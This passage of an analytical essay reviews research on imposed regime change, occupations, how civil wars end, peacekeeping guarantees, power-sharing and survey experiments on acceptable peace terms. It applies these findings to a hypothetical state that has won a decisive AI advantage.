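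The 40% figure needs a comparison, though, because outsiders often overthrow governments that are already fighting rebels, and some of those countries would have had a civil war anyway. A reply to Downes in the Boston Review similarly argues that a case against regime change must show both that it often fails and that leaving the old regime in place would have been better. It might not have been better if that regime was murdering its own people.

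### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from differences in what they count. Lo and colleagues count only wars between states, so a country's collapse into civil war does not count against their result. After the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, Iraq as a state did not fight it again, but more than a hundred thousand Iraqis died in the violence that followed. In Afghanistan, American forces removed the Taliban from power in 2001 and fought them as insurgents for twenty years, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Reiter describes both countries as evidence that imposing a regime ends military threats between states, though someone who cares about the people living there would call both cases failures.

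| What the researcher counts | What happens after an imposed regime change |
|---|---|
| New war between the same states | Less likely after wars that end this way, though the effect fades with puppets (Lo and colleagues) |
| Relations between the two states | Worse more often than better (Downes and O'Rourke) |
| Civil war in the target state | Within ten years in more than 40% of cases (Bunk) |

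The studies measured different outcomes, but that explains only part of their disagreement. According to the Cato Institute's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, Downes and O'Rourke also found that regime change rarely reduced later conflict between the two states by much, and this outcome is closer to what Lo and colleagues measured. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the cases studied. Lo and colleagues compare countries that had all just fought a war, after which a defeated government that survives may well want revenge. Many other regime changes happen in weak countries that were never likely to attack the intervener, so replacing their governments removes little danger and can create a lot of resentment. Regime change may therefore prevent another war when serious enemies have just fought a major one, but do harm in most other cases. Those other cases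 would include a winner that gained its AI lead without a war.

Outsiders seldom succeed in installing a democracy, which might otherwise solve both problems because its pacifying effect lasts and its leaders need support at home. The Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* reports that, on average, states become little more democratic after an imposed regime change. It advises interveners to concentrate on changing institutions, because removing only the leader achieves little. Interveners usually have to stay for years to do this.

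### Why most occupations fail

Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, studied how often victors' occupations succeed. He defines an occupation as temporary control of a territory by a state that claims no permanent right to it. He judged 24 cases that began between 1815 and 1982, one of which, Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza, had not ended. He counts an occupation as a success if it secured the occupier's interests long after the troops had left and was worth the cost. By that standard, seven succeeded (29%), four had mixed results and thirteen failed (54%).

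His explanation is that an occupier needs a long time to change anything, but the longer it stays, the more people resist it and the more its own voters want to leave. The occupation of Japan began with 450,000 troops and lasted nearly seven years. Edelstein thinks both sides will put up with this under three conditions:

- The occupied people need help to rebuild. Of the thirteen occupations where they did not, eleven failed. Of the seven where they did, five succeeded.
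- Both sides fear the same outside enemy.
- The occupier's promise to leave is believable.

Six of the seven successful occupations began between 1943 and 1945, and for most of them the common enemy came from the early Cold War. This also undermines another of Edelstein's findings, a tentative one, that occupations that set out to remake a country's politics and economy did better than those that only sought security. Sorting his cases by date as well as by aim removes the pattern.

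| Type of occupation | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaking the country, begun 1943 to 1945 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Remaking the country, begun at other times | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Security only (none begun 1943 to 1945) | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Outside those three years, none of the nine ambitious occupations succeeded. Germany and Japan therefore do not show that an occupier will do better by attempting more.

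Edelstein thought the numbers too small for the usual significance test. He judged each occupation's success himself, and he accepts that his three conditions are partly results of success, since people are more likely to think they need an occupier who is doing well. His later book, which covers 26 cases, describes the same dilemma, according to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*.

Success by Edelstein's definition is also very weak evidence of legitimacy. He counts the Soviet occupation of North Korea as a success because the country stayed in the communist bloc throughout the Cold War. Because he weighs results against costs, an occupier with a cheap automated army would rate as more successful for the same results, even if the occupied people were no better off.

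When the United States left Cuba in 1902, it kept the right to return if there was serious disorder. That gave the Liberals a reason to cause disorder after they lost the 1905 elections, and the Americans came back in 1906. A winner that promised to step in whenever another country became unstable would give every losing party there the same incentive.

The occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat, from 1815 to 1818, is the only success from outside the 1940s, and it worked without a common enemy. Edelstein rates the promise to leave as highly credible because several powers made it together. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria allowed themselves up to five years and left after three. Presumably none of them wanted another to stay in France alone. The members of an AI coalition could restrain one another in the same way, as long as no single member controlled all the systems.

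### A victor beyond challenge

No case in any of these datasets has a victor that was permanently beyond challenge. The states that defeated Napoleon had to watch one another as well as France. The United States in 1945 had to worry about the Soviet Union, which had nuclear weapons within a few years. The models therefore estimate how peace lasts among states that might fight again, and applying them to a winner with a decisive advantage means extrapolating beyond their data.

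If Werner is right that wars recur when power shifts, a winner would face no new war while its lead lasted, whatever terms it imposed. The lower risk of war that Lo and colleagues found would then be no reason to replace other governments, and replacing them would still be likely to cause civil wars and create resentful clients. The winner might use AI police to protect its chosen leaders from revolt, but those leaders would then need to please only the winner, and their people would lose what influence they had.

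A winner that expected to lose its lead would have a better reason to want friendly governments in place by then. But puppet governments keep the peace less reliably over time, so they would be least useful when the winner needed them. Democracies seem to keep the peace for longer, but outsiders have rarely managed to create one, and a winner that succeeded would have to accept that voters might choose a government it disliked.

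## Statistical studies of how civil wars end

After a civil war, the former enemies usually have to live under one government, and at least one side has to give up its weapons, whereas two states that stop fighting can each keep their army. Countries disarmed by an AI winner would be in a similar position to the former enemies in a civil war, so in this respect civil wars are a closer comparison than wars between states. Caplan and Hoeffler (2017), in *Why peace endures*, find that 59 of the 105 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2013 went back to war at least once.

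### Victories and negotiated deals

Civil wars that ended in a deal have restarted more often than those that one side won, although diplomats usually try to end them by negotiation. The political scientist Robert Harrison Wagner suggested in 1993 that this is because a government formed by a deal contains groups that can still go back to war, while a victory destroys the loser's organisation. Licklider (1995), in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993*, tested this on 91 civil wars. Peace tended to last longer after a victory, but only in wars over identity, such as those between ethnic or religious groups. Genocide was also more likely after a victory. For outsiders who want to reduce violence, the ending that best prevents another war may therefore also expose the losers to mass killing.

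Toft (2010), in *Ending Civil Wars*, made a similar comparison for wars that ended between 1940 and 2002. She included a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths a year on average and each side could do the other serious damage.

| How the war ended | Wars | Restarted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
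| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

The gap grew when Toft accounted for what each war was about and how deadly it was. A negotiated settlement then raised the chance of another war by 27 percentage points compared with all other endings.

Toft's explanation, also given in *Peace through Security*, is that a lasting peace needs both rewards and threats. Settlements give each side a share of power but no credible punishment for breaking the deal. Governments that win can punish their enemies but seldom offer them much. She thinks rebels who win tend to do both. Her example is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's rebels took power in 1986. Other rebels fought his government in the north for most of the next twenty years, so the example is not very reassuring.

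The difference between settlements and victories also rests on very few wars. If two of the five failed settlements had held, their failure rate would have been 13%, about the same as for victories. Toft's results for settlements and for rebel victories were no longer statistically significant when she accounted for national income, though she had no income figures for more than half of her wars.

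Victories also tend to come in wars after which peace is easier to keep. Joakim Kreutz, in a paper for the German research institute IDOS (2015), found that wars that ended in victory had lasted about six months on average, while those that ended in a peace agreement had lasted almost five years. Some of the short wars were little more than coup attempts. After six months of fighting, a country usually has fewer dead, fewer refugees and fewer men whose only trade is fighting than it would after five years, so it would probably have had a better chance of peace however the war ended.

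This also weakens the strategist Edward Luttwak's 1999 argument that outsiders should "give war a chance" and let the two sides fight until one wins or both are exhausted. Kreutz found only nine victories in conflicts that had lasted five years or more, so the alternative to a negotiated deal in a long war is usually more fighting.

Toft also concludes that the evidence does not support the idea that settlements save lives, since wars that ended in settlements had killed about twice as large a share of the population as wars that ended in victory. But the settled wars had lasted 173 months on average, against 66 months for the others. People often agree to negotiate because a war has been long and bloody, so the higher death toll may be a cause of the settlement.

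### The record since 1990

Before 1990 there were hardly any settlements to study. By the count in Toft's earlier paper, 66 of the 79 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1989 ended in victory and only eight in a settlement. In the 1990s there were 15 victories and 16 settlements. Toft thinks settlements became more common mainly because the superpowers stopped arming their clients and the United States came under pressure to stop civil wars abroad. Howard and Stark give more weight to ideas. In *How Civil Wars End*, they argue that governments in the American-led order of the 1990s came to see a negotiated settlement as the proper way to end a civil war. On either account, later settlements had more foreign support than earlier ones, so the failures of the earlier ones may be a poor guide to how the later ones fare.

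E-International Relations' *Negotiated Settlements of Civil Wars vs. Victories* separates the wars in Toft's data that ended from 1990 onwards, but there are too few for a proper statistical test. Caplan and Hoeffler got a larger sample, 205 periods of peace that began between 1990 and 2013, by including conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths a year. The risk of another war was about 2.8 times as high after a settlement as after a victory. Rebel victories were not clearly safer than settlements, but the sample included only nine rebel victories. The advantage of victories also disappeared when Caplan and Hoeffler repeated the test on the two-thirds of their cases with data on ethnicity.

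In *Sustaining Peace After Civil War*, Gromes (2025) studied 48 civil wars that ended between 1990 and 2009, each with at least 1,000 deaths. He found that peace agreements were as strongly linked to lasting peace as victories were, and that ceasefires did worse than either.

Ceasefires probably explain part of this disagreement. Caplan and Hoeffler's main comparison groups them with full peace agreements, although a ceasefire stops the fighting without resolving the dispute. When Caplan and Hoeffler separated the two, the risk of renewed war was 3.6 times as high after a ceasefire as after a victory, but only 2.1 times as high after a peace agreement, and the second difference was barely significant. Since 1990, peace has probably lasted nearly as long after full agreements as after victories, and perhaps just as long. Gromes thinks ceasefires fail partly because they tend to end the most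 difficult conflicts, and partly because outsiders have less confidence in them and send fewer peacekeepers.

### Peace by disabling the loser

If Wagner is right that victory keeps the peace by destroying the loser's ability to organise, a winner with a decisive AI advantage could do this far more thoroughly than any army. It could take its rivals' weapons, read their messages and stop rebellions before they began. By the measure these studies use, the resulting peace might be the most stable on record.

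That measure leaves out much of what the losers would care about. Caplan and Hoeffler's data record fighting between a government and an organised armed opposition, so a massacre of people who cannot fight back does not count as a return to war. They note that the data omit the killings of 1972 in Burundi, when an army led by the Tutsi minority killed at least 100,000 Hutu. Toft also excludes massacres and genocides. Given these exclusions and Licklider's finding about genocide, some victories may look peaceful in the statistics partly because the losers could no longer defend themselves.

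Disabling the losers doesn't seem to be necessary for peace, either. Kreutz looked at cases in which former rebels joined the government after the war. Peace lasted at least five years in 22 of the 30 cases where the rebels had been defeated (73%) and in 18 of the 24 where they had signed a peace agreement (75%). New rebel groups were more common after victories than after agreements.

Gromes also examined 43 pairs of former enemies to see whether war resumed whenever it was militarily possible. War was more likely to resume if both sides could still fight, especially if they had kept separate forces. But in the PRIF interview *How Can Sustainable Peace Be Achieved?*, he said that peace often held even then, as long as both sides' political concerns had been addressed. A victor can therefore get much of the stability it wants by giving people fewer reasons to rebel.

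### Why disarming is the hardest step

Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) argues that the sides in a civil war often find terms both could accept, but have trouble carrying them out. A state that signs a peace treaty can keep its army and fortify its border in case the other side cheats. Rebels who make peace must eventually leave their strongholds and hand in their weapons, and the government has to let former enemies into its army. Each side then becomes easy to attack, and each knows the other can see this.

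Suppose a government and a rebel army each have 10,000 soldiers and agree to disband 1,000 a month. For the first few months, either side could still defend itself if the other stopped disbanding. But at some point the rebels will have too few soldiers to survive an attack, and the government can wait until then to strike. The rebels can work this out before they start, so they may refuse to disband even the first thousand. Going more slowly delays the danger but doesn't remove it. Walter thinks that even a plan with a 95% chance of working may be unacceptable to people who expect to die if it fails.

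A *third-party guarantee* is a promise by an outsider to enforce a settlement against whichever side breaks it. In Walter's view, it can make disarmament safe enough to try. She thinks people will believe the promise only under three conditions:

- The outsider has reasons of its own to keep the promise, such as an alliance, investments or old colonial ties.
- It is willing to use force, and has at least as much force as whichever side might cheat.
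- It shows its determination in advance, for example by stationing troops where an attack would draw them in.

Britain met these conditions in Zimbabwe in 1979. The rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government took office. Some of the troops stayed in the camps where the rebels gathered, many of which were near the border so that the rebels could flee if they had to. Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, later called the troops "really vital" because they stopped the white government's forces from attacking the camps.

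Rwanda is an example of outsiders leaving when they had little reason to stay. The United Nations sent about 2,500 troops to support a peace agreement signed in 1993. After extremists killed ten Belgian peacekeepers in April 1994, Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council cut the force to a few hundred during the genocide.

Walter tested her argument on 41 civil wars from 1940 to 1990. All six wars with an outside guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. Those two, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, still fit the theory fairly well because the parties had fought mostly with armed peasants or hired tribesmen and had no large armies of their own to disband.

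The contrast is smaller than it looks, because most of the 35 wars without a guarantee never had formal peace talks. Only 17 of the 41 wars did. Among those, talks succeeded in all six wars with a guarantee and in two of the eleven without one. The difference is still large, but some of it comes from the way Walter classified her cases. She counted a large foreign force as a guarantee if it had brought peace to the country, which makes it hard for such a guarantee to fail. Outsiders may also prefer to give guarantees when both sides already want to stop fighting. In *Committing to Peace*, a later book covering wars up to 1992, Walter says more cautiously that talks with outside help "almost always" succeeded.

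Some of Walter's successes also did not last. Toft lists Angola, Iraq, Lebanon, the Philippines and Sudan as the five countries where negotiated settlements later failed. Lebanon and Sudan account for three of Walter's six guaranteed settlements. Guarantees seem very good at getting two armies through the first few dangerous years, which is mainly what Walter claims. What happens after the guarantor leaves depends on how the country is governed.

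### Sharing power

*Power-sharing* means rules that guarantee former opponents a share of government, the army, territory or the economy. The political scientists Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie found that settlements with such rules were more likely to last, and that peace held best when a settlement combined several kinds. Walter's cases include examples of all four kinds.

- **Political:** Colombia's two main parties agreed in 1958 to split government posts equally and take turns holding the presidency.
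- **Military:** Sudan's agreement of 1972 divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners.
- **Territorial:** The same agreement gave southern Sudan a regional government.
- **Economic:** It also gave that government enough tax revenue to manage without help from the richer north.

A combination works better because each part protects the others. A regional government with no revenue has to please the national government, and one with revenue but no soldiers can lose everything in a coup. A group that has a regional government, revenue and soldiers can stay safe even if it loses an election.

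Sharing military power may matter most. Hartzell and Hoddie studied sixteen peace agreements signed between 1980 and 1996 and found that the prospects for peace were best where the parties fully carried out the rules on sharing the army. Caplan and Hoeffler cite a study by Martin that found that sharing territory and military posts did more for peace than pacts between political leaders. Mugabe seems to have also put the army first, saying in 1977 that he would rather control it and give Ian Smith, the white prime minister, every seat in parliament than the other way round.

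These findings are subject to selection bias, since enemies who trust each other a little may share more power and also fight less. Researchers also disagree about the details. For example, Caplan and Hoeffler found no evidence that regional autonomy made peace last longer after 1990.

Power-sharing can also be unfair to people who never took up arms. If every armed group gets a ministry, peaceful parties have to compete for what is left, and other ambitious people learn that violence is rewarded. Kreutz therefore wants negotiators to include civilians and not treat armed groups as the only representatives of their communities. A settlement that included civilians would do better on the procedural test of legitimacy, though the armed groups may be slower to sign it.

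### Peacekeepers and carrying out the deal

The United Nations is the most common guarantor today, and it usually sends peacekeepers with the consent of the parties. Page Fortna found that UN missions cut the risk of renewed civil war by about half in the decade after the Cold War. Caplan and Hoeffler, using different data over a longer period, found no clear effect overall, though missions did seem to help when they supported a settlement.

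| Ending | Risk of another war compared with a victory |
|---|---|
| Settlement without UN peacekeepers | 167% higher |
| Settlement with UN peacekeepers | About 44% lower |

If these estimates are right, a settlement with peacekeepers is at least as durable as a victory. But they rest on only 20 missions, and selection bias may distort them. In the same data, more UN police were associated with a lower risk of war and more UN troops with a higher risk, probably because the UN sends more troops where it expects trouble.

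Missions with a mandate to disarm fighters and help them return to civilian life did particularly well, with a 69% lower risk. This fits Walter's argument that disarmament is the dangerous step. Kreutz likewise found that orderly demobilisation was the best single protection against another war. Even where it succeeded, however, one conflict in five resumed within ten years.

Walter's later statistical work found little evidence that peacekeepers made peace last longer. In 2021, however, she joined Lise Howard and Fortna in a review, *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, which concluded that peacekeeping does a great deal to reduce violence and prevent wars from restarting. Gromes is less optimistic about hard cases. He compared 22 missions and found that small, cautious ones kept the peace only where conditions were already favourable. Conditions are especially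 difficult when evenly matched armies have fought an intense ethnic war without a clear result. In the most difficult cases he studied, peace failed every time.

Peace also lasts longer when the parties carry out more of what they agreed to. Madhav Joshi and Michael Quinn showed this using the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame database that tracks, year by year, how much of each major peace agreement since 1989 has been put into practice. Some of the causation must run the other way, because renewed fighting halts work such as building schools and holding local elections. But each completed step also gives the other side some evidence that the promises are sincere, which may be more useful than another clause in the treaty.

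### El Salvador and Sudan

The war in El Salvador killed about 75,000 people between 1980 and 1992, and neither side could win it. The FMLN guerrillas, a coalition of five left-wing groups, fought their way into the capital in 1989 but could not hold it. With the Cold War ending, the United States had less reason to keep paying for the government's army. The two sides signed a final agreement in January 1992 after nearly two years of UN mediation.

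The government agreed to cut the army by about half, dismiss officers with the worst human rights records and abolish two hated security forces. It also agreed to create a new civilian police force, with some places reserved for former guerrillas. The FMLN would disarm and become a political party, and many of its fighters would receive land. The agreement didn't give the FMLN cabinet seats, so the two sides shared power mostly in the security forces and, to a smaller extent, the economy.

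The FMLN was to disband its fighters in five roughly equal groups, while the government carried out its promises on a matching timetable. When the government fell behind on land and police reform, the FMLN stopped disbanding. UN officials worked out a new timetable, and the last group demobilised in December 1992, six weeks late.

The FMLN still did not entirely trust the government. In May 1993 a hidden store of its weapons blew up in Nicaragua, and its leaders had to admit that they had kept back a large part of their arsenal. As Walter's theory would predict, they had kept some protection in case the government cheated. The government could have used this as an excuse to abandon the deal. Instead the UN supervised the destruction of the remaining weapons, and the FMLN took part in the 1994 elections. It lost, but won the presidency in 2009.

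By the standards of these studies, El Salvador is a clear success because it never went back to civil war, though gangs later gave it one of the highest murder rates in the world. It had an impartial outsider on the ground, a timetable that let each side stop complying if the other did, and an army too weakened and too closely watched to take revenge.

Sudan's 1972 agreement ended seventeen years of war between the mainly Muslim, Arabic-speaking north and the south. Its written terms were among the most thorough of the time, and included the southern government, tax revenue and mixed army command described above. Its outside guarantee was the weakest in Walter's study. Haile Selassie, the emperor of neighbouring Ethiopia, personally promised that returning rebels would not suffer reprisals, but he lost his throne two years later.

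The peace lasted for eleven years anyway, largely because President Gaafar Nimeiri needed southern support against his enemies in the north. His interests changed when he made peace in 1977 with northern opponents who disliked the agreement, and when prospectors found oil in the south the next year. Nimeiri tried to move the regional boundary so that the oilfields would lie in the north. In 1983 his government ordered southern soldiers to redeploy northwards, and some of them mutinied. He then split the southern region into three and imposed Islamic law on the whole country. The war that followed lasted until 2005, and about two million people died.

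Southerners did not unite against him. Some southern politicians had asked for the region to be divided because they thought the Dinka, its largest people, had too much power. *Conflict among Former Allies after Civil War Settlement* (Licklider and Atlas, 1999) examines splits like this between former allies in Sudan, Zimbabwe, Chad and Lebanon. In Zimbabwe, a few years after the Commonwealth troops had left, Mugabe's army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where many people supported a rival liberation movement that had fought on his side. Britain had guaranteed only the transition to a new government, not how that government would use its power.

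The south's share of the army could not stop Nimeiri from breaking his word, but it meant that doing so led to a war. He might have avoided that war if he had judged the danger better. By 1983 Sudan, unlike El Salvador, had no outsider to slow the escalation when one side broke its promises.

### A winner stronger than every guarantor

Walter's second condition rules out a third-party guarantee against a winner with a decisive AI advantage. A guarantor needs at least as much force as the side that might cheat, and by definition no outsider would have that much. Other countries could send observers whose reports might embarrass the winner, but the observers in El Salvador had the backing of foreign governments that could withhold money and weapons. The same imbalance of force makes Walter's successful cases a poor guide to whether the winner would keep its promises. In *Designing Transitions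 from Civil War*, she counts treaties as successful settlements only if they were between groups that could go on fighting, which excludes treaties that one side imposed after it had won. Nearly anything a winner with a decisive AI advantage signed would be an imposed treaty.

A guarantee of a civil war settlement also only has to last until the new army and government are working. By then, both sides should have their own people inside the institutions that could harm them. Countries that a winner had disarmed might never reach this stage. They would be as exposed after fifty years as on the first day, unless the winner let them into whatever body controlled its AI systems.

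Political power-sharing alone would therefore give the winner's former rivals very little. The winner could offer them half the seats in a world parliament and still ignore every vote they won, which is roughly the bargain Mugabe said he would refuse. The useful equivalent of Sudan's mixed army command would be a share of control over the AI systems, so that the winner could not use them against other countries unless people chosen by those countries agreed. Even this would fail if a few engineers could bypass it.

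Rivals could demand such a share much more easily before anyone had won. Gromes found that peace is more stable when each side's political benefits match its military strength, but the link was weaker than he had expected. If only that match mattered, the most stable settlement after a decisive AI victory would give the losers nothing. Because the link is weaker, a winner need not fear that generosity to weak countries would in itself endanger the peace. Kreutz's figures on defeated rebels who joined the government also suggest this.

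But most victors in civil wars had practical reasons to be generous: they needed taxpayers, soldiers and foreign recognition, and the rebels' supporters might take up arms again if they got nothing. If Nimeiri had had an automated economy and army in 1983, he could have taken the oil and abolished the southern government without a war. The 1972 agreement would then have counted as a success in statistics that track only renewed fighting.

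## Experiments and surveys on which peace terms people accept

Survey experiments can measure whether people accept a settlement's terms, which records of renewed fighting cannot. Researchers describe a peace deal to many people, randomly vary one of its terms and compare the answers. Because chance decides who sees which version, a clear difference between the groups most likely comes from the term that varied.

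### Money and sacred values

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments of this kind with 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone read about a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful concession from their own side. One third saw only that deal, one third saw it with an added benefit, and one third with a symbolic concession by the enemy. These are three of the six deals.

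| Who answered | What their side gives up | Added benefit | Symbolic concession by the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
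| Refugees | Any return to homes inside Israel, and Palestinians also recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognises the historic legitimacy of the right of return |

Nobody in the experiments liked these concessions, but some people said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify them. Ginges and colleagues classed the issue as a sacred value for this group, which included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees. The added benefit made everyone else less hostile to the deal, but it made people with sacred values angrier and more supportive of violence against it, even when the benefit was safety instead of money.

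The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. These concessions roughly halved the odds that a student would feel intense anger or disgust, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters, though the difference in average support was not quite statistically significant. People who saw a symbolic concession were no more confident that the deal would work, so they were probably responding to the gesture itself. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in a 2006 interview that Israel should first apologise for the Palestinians' tragedy of 1948, and the two sides could then negotiate over the right of return.

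Gestures can also fail. The Loop's *Apologies, forgiveness, and the peace-agreement divide in Colombia* reports that apologies by armed groups had no effect on average, because Colombians who opposed the peace agreement reacted badly to them. The Israeli and Palestinian concessions may have worked better because each required the enemy to give up something it held sacred, while an apology can require very little sacrifice.

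A winner could easily afford any of the sums in the table. But if people in other countries regard self-government as sacred, offering them a fortune to give it up could make them more hostile than offering nothing. The winner might do better to recognise their right to govern themselves and give up some claim that its own citizens value.

### Compensation in Cyprus and Northern Ireland

People don't always object to money in a settlement. *Shaping sustainable peace* (Sudulich, Morgan-Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2019 conjoint survey experiment with 817 Greek Cypriots and 804 Turkish Cypriots. Each person made five choices, each between two complete settlements whose features the researchers had combined at random. If people don't care about a feature, they will choose settlements that include it about half the time.

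The two communities disagreed most about land. Turkish Cypriots chose settlements that left the town of Morphou under Turkish Cypriot control 58% of the time, compared with 38% for Greek Cypriots. But both communities wanted generous compensation for lost property. Greek Cypriots chose settlements with the largest payments 58% of the time, and Turkish Cypriots 54%. This fits with the earlier experiments, because these payments make up for a loss people have already suffered, whereas the payments in those experiments were for something people refused to sell.

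Sudulich and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 738 adults in Northern Ireland, where unionists and nationalists were about as far apart on the location of the customs border after Brexit. The two groups also disagreed about extra public spending. Nationalists favoured a 10% increase, while unionists preferred spending to match the rest of the United Kingdom's, perhaps because they also saw the budget as a sign of which country they belonged to.

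Rules for sharing power had little effect on whether people in either place accepted a settlement, and the two communities hardly differed over them. Yet such rules seem to help settlements last. Large-scale fighting had ended decades earlier in both places, so people may have felt safe enough to give these rules little weight. People whom a winner had just disarmed would probably care more. But a winner that relied on polls to design a settlement could still end up with generous payments and weak protections.

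Greek and Turkish Cypriots also disagreed about outside guarantors. Greek Cypriots would accept almost anyone except the old guarantors (Britain, Greece and Turkey). Turkish Cypriots disliked every arrangement involving third countries, particularly members of the European Union. A guarantor that the winner considers neutral may not seem neutral to the people it is supposed to protect.

### Generosity to former rebels in Colombia

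In 2016 the Colombian government signed a peace agreement with the FARC, a guerrilla army it had fought for more than fifty years. Voters narrowly rejected it in a referendum, and Congress then passed a revised version. Most participants in the Colombian experiments were ordinary citizens, not rebels, so their answers show how much generosity to a weaker enemy the stronger side's public will tolerate, which matters if the winner has to answer to voters.

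Colombians wanted peace but disliked much of what the rebels wanted in exchange. *Elite Political Cues and Attitude Formation in Post-Conflict Contexts* (Garbiras-Díaz, García-Sánchez and Matanock, 2020) reports a survey of 1,391 people in the areas worst affected by the war. In late 2017, 53% of them supported the peace agreement as a whole.

| Term | Support |
|---|---|
| Helping farmers replace illegal crops | 83% |
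| Extra seats in Congress for conflict areas | 68% |
| Letting the FARC form a political party | 36% |
| Amnesty for former FARC members | 25% |

Tellez (2019), in *Peace agreement design and public support for peace*, found that Colombians cared most about how former fighters were treated, though rural people cared more than others about material terms. Carlin, Love and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfall to Peace*, found at least as much resistance to the FARC's entry into politics. In July 2016 they asked 2,807 people online to choose between lists of terms that the negotiators had already agreed. Including the FARC's right to form a party made people 13 percentage points less likely to choose a list, the largest negative effect of any term. The most popular term was twenty years in jail for human rights abusers who refused to confess and make amends.

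In another of their experiments, 3,400 people read about Felipe, an ordinary FARC member who had taken part in a kidnapping. He had admitted it and given up his weapons, and he would not go to jail. Some people read that he could run for office and others that he could not. They then rated the outcome on a seven-point scale that combined its fairness with its value for peace and reconciliation. Letting Felipe run lowered the rating by 0.67 points. The result was almost the same when 1,000 of them answered again seven months later.

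Colombians also judged a term by who supported it. In *Could Colombia's Peace Process Still Be Derailed?*, Matanock and Garbiras Díaz asked 1,390 people in conflict areas in 2015 about giving those areas more representation in the lower house of Congress. Support was 44.4% when they described this only as part of the peace process, but 31% when they said that the FARC endorsed it, even though all respondents lived in areas that would benefit.

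The resistance was probably greater elsewhere. Tellez's *Worlds Apart* found that Colombians in conflict zones were more willing than others to grant armed groups political concessions. People who had lived safely away from the war had less to gain from ending it, and a winner's citizens might be in the same position. Politicians can also overestimate this resistance. Williamson's *What do politicians know about citizens' preferences for peace agreement provisions?* found that Colombian legislators guessed that 38% of people supported the reserved seats, when just over 54% did.

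Support for extra representation was 44%, 54% and 68% in these surveys, but their wording, dates and samples differed, so the percentages are only rough guides to public opinion. The effects of randomly changing one term, such as the FARC's endorsement, are more reliable.

### Broken promises of restraint

A winner might promise not to use its power against others, and voters or foreign governments might punish it for breaking that promise. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) tested the foreign reaction on 1,515 American adults. They read about a future in which China or Japan announced a huge military build-up, and half also learned that this departed from an earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

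Learning about the broken commitment reduced the share of Americans who thought they would believe China's future promises by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the fall was only 5 points and not statistically significant. People were no less willing to work with either government, and only three of the eight comparisons using other measures of reputation showed a clear loss. Such distrust would do little to restrain a winner that needed no partners.

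The evidence on whether voters punish their own leaders for breaking promises is mixed. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans thought less of a president who promised to stay out of a foreign conflict and then joined it, and Quek found something similar in 2017. But Takei and Paolino repeated the first experiment in 2021 and found that such a president lost no support compared with one who had behaved consistently (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022). Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking promises to foreign adversaries if the country seemed to gain from it.

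### Bargaining with the powerless

Economists have studied unequal power in simple games with real money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Proposers typically offer 40% to 50%, and responders reject about half of offers below 20%. In the dictator game, the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. The average gift is a little over a quarter of the money, and about a third of people give nothing.

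Michel Handgraaf and colleagues tested games in which a rejection destroyed only part of the proposer's share. Proposers offered less as the responder's power to do damage fell, but offered more again when the responder had no power at all, apparently because they then felt responsible for a helpless person. Responders did not expect the higher offers and preferred to have some power.

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found that 30% to 40% of players rejected an unfair offer even though the proposer kept the money and only they lost by refusing. A winner could therefore meet resistance that makes no strategic sense. But the players risked small sums rather than their homes or lives, and most were strangers with nothing to avenge, so the games are better evidence that people care about fairness than of how much they would give up for it.

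### Who people trust with AI

In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI well. In the median country, just over half trusted the European Union, a little over a third trusted the United States and about a quarter trusted China. People therefore had less trust in the two countries most likely to gain a decisive advantage. But "regulating AI" suggests rules for products such as chatbots, and people who trust a government to write those rules may not want it to control systems that could disarm their own country.

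Most people have had little reason to think about that second possibility. Even in Colombia's conflict areas, after years of public argument, only 14.4% of people could name the maximum prison sentence under the agreement. People asked who should control superintelligence, or who should share the income from it, would know even less about the subject. Their answers would probably also change if they were told who would pay or which leader supported the idea.

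### When the winner can shape the answers

Even well-informed people may not do what they said they would when a choice becomes real. In a national survey that Carlin and colleagues used, 38% of the people who answered before Colombia's referendum said they would vote for the peace agreement and 20% said they would vote against it, but the agreement lost. A gap like this can arise when people change their minds, stay at home or hide their views. After one actor gains a decisive AI advantage, fear could make surveys overstate support by much more, because people who believe that the winner reads their private messages have a good reason to tell a pollster that the new order is fair.

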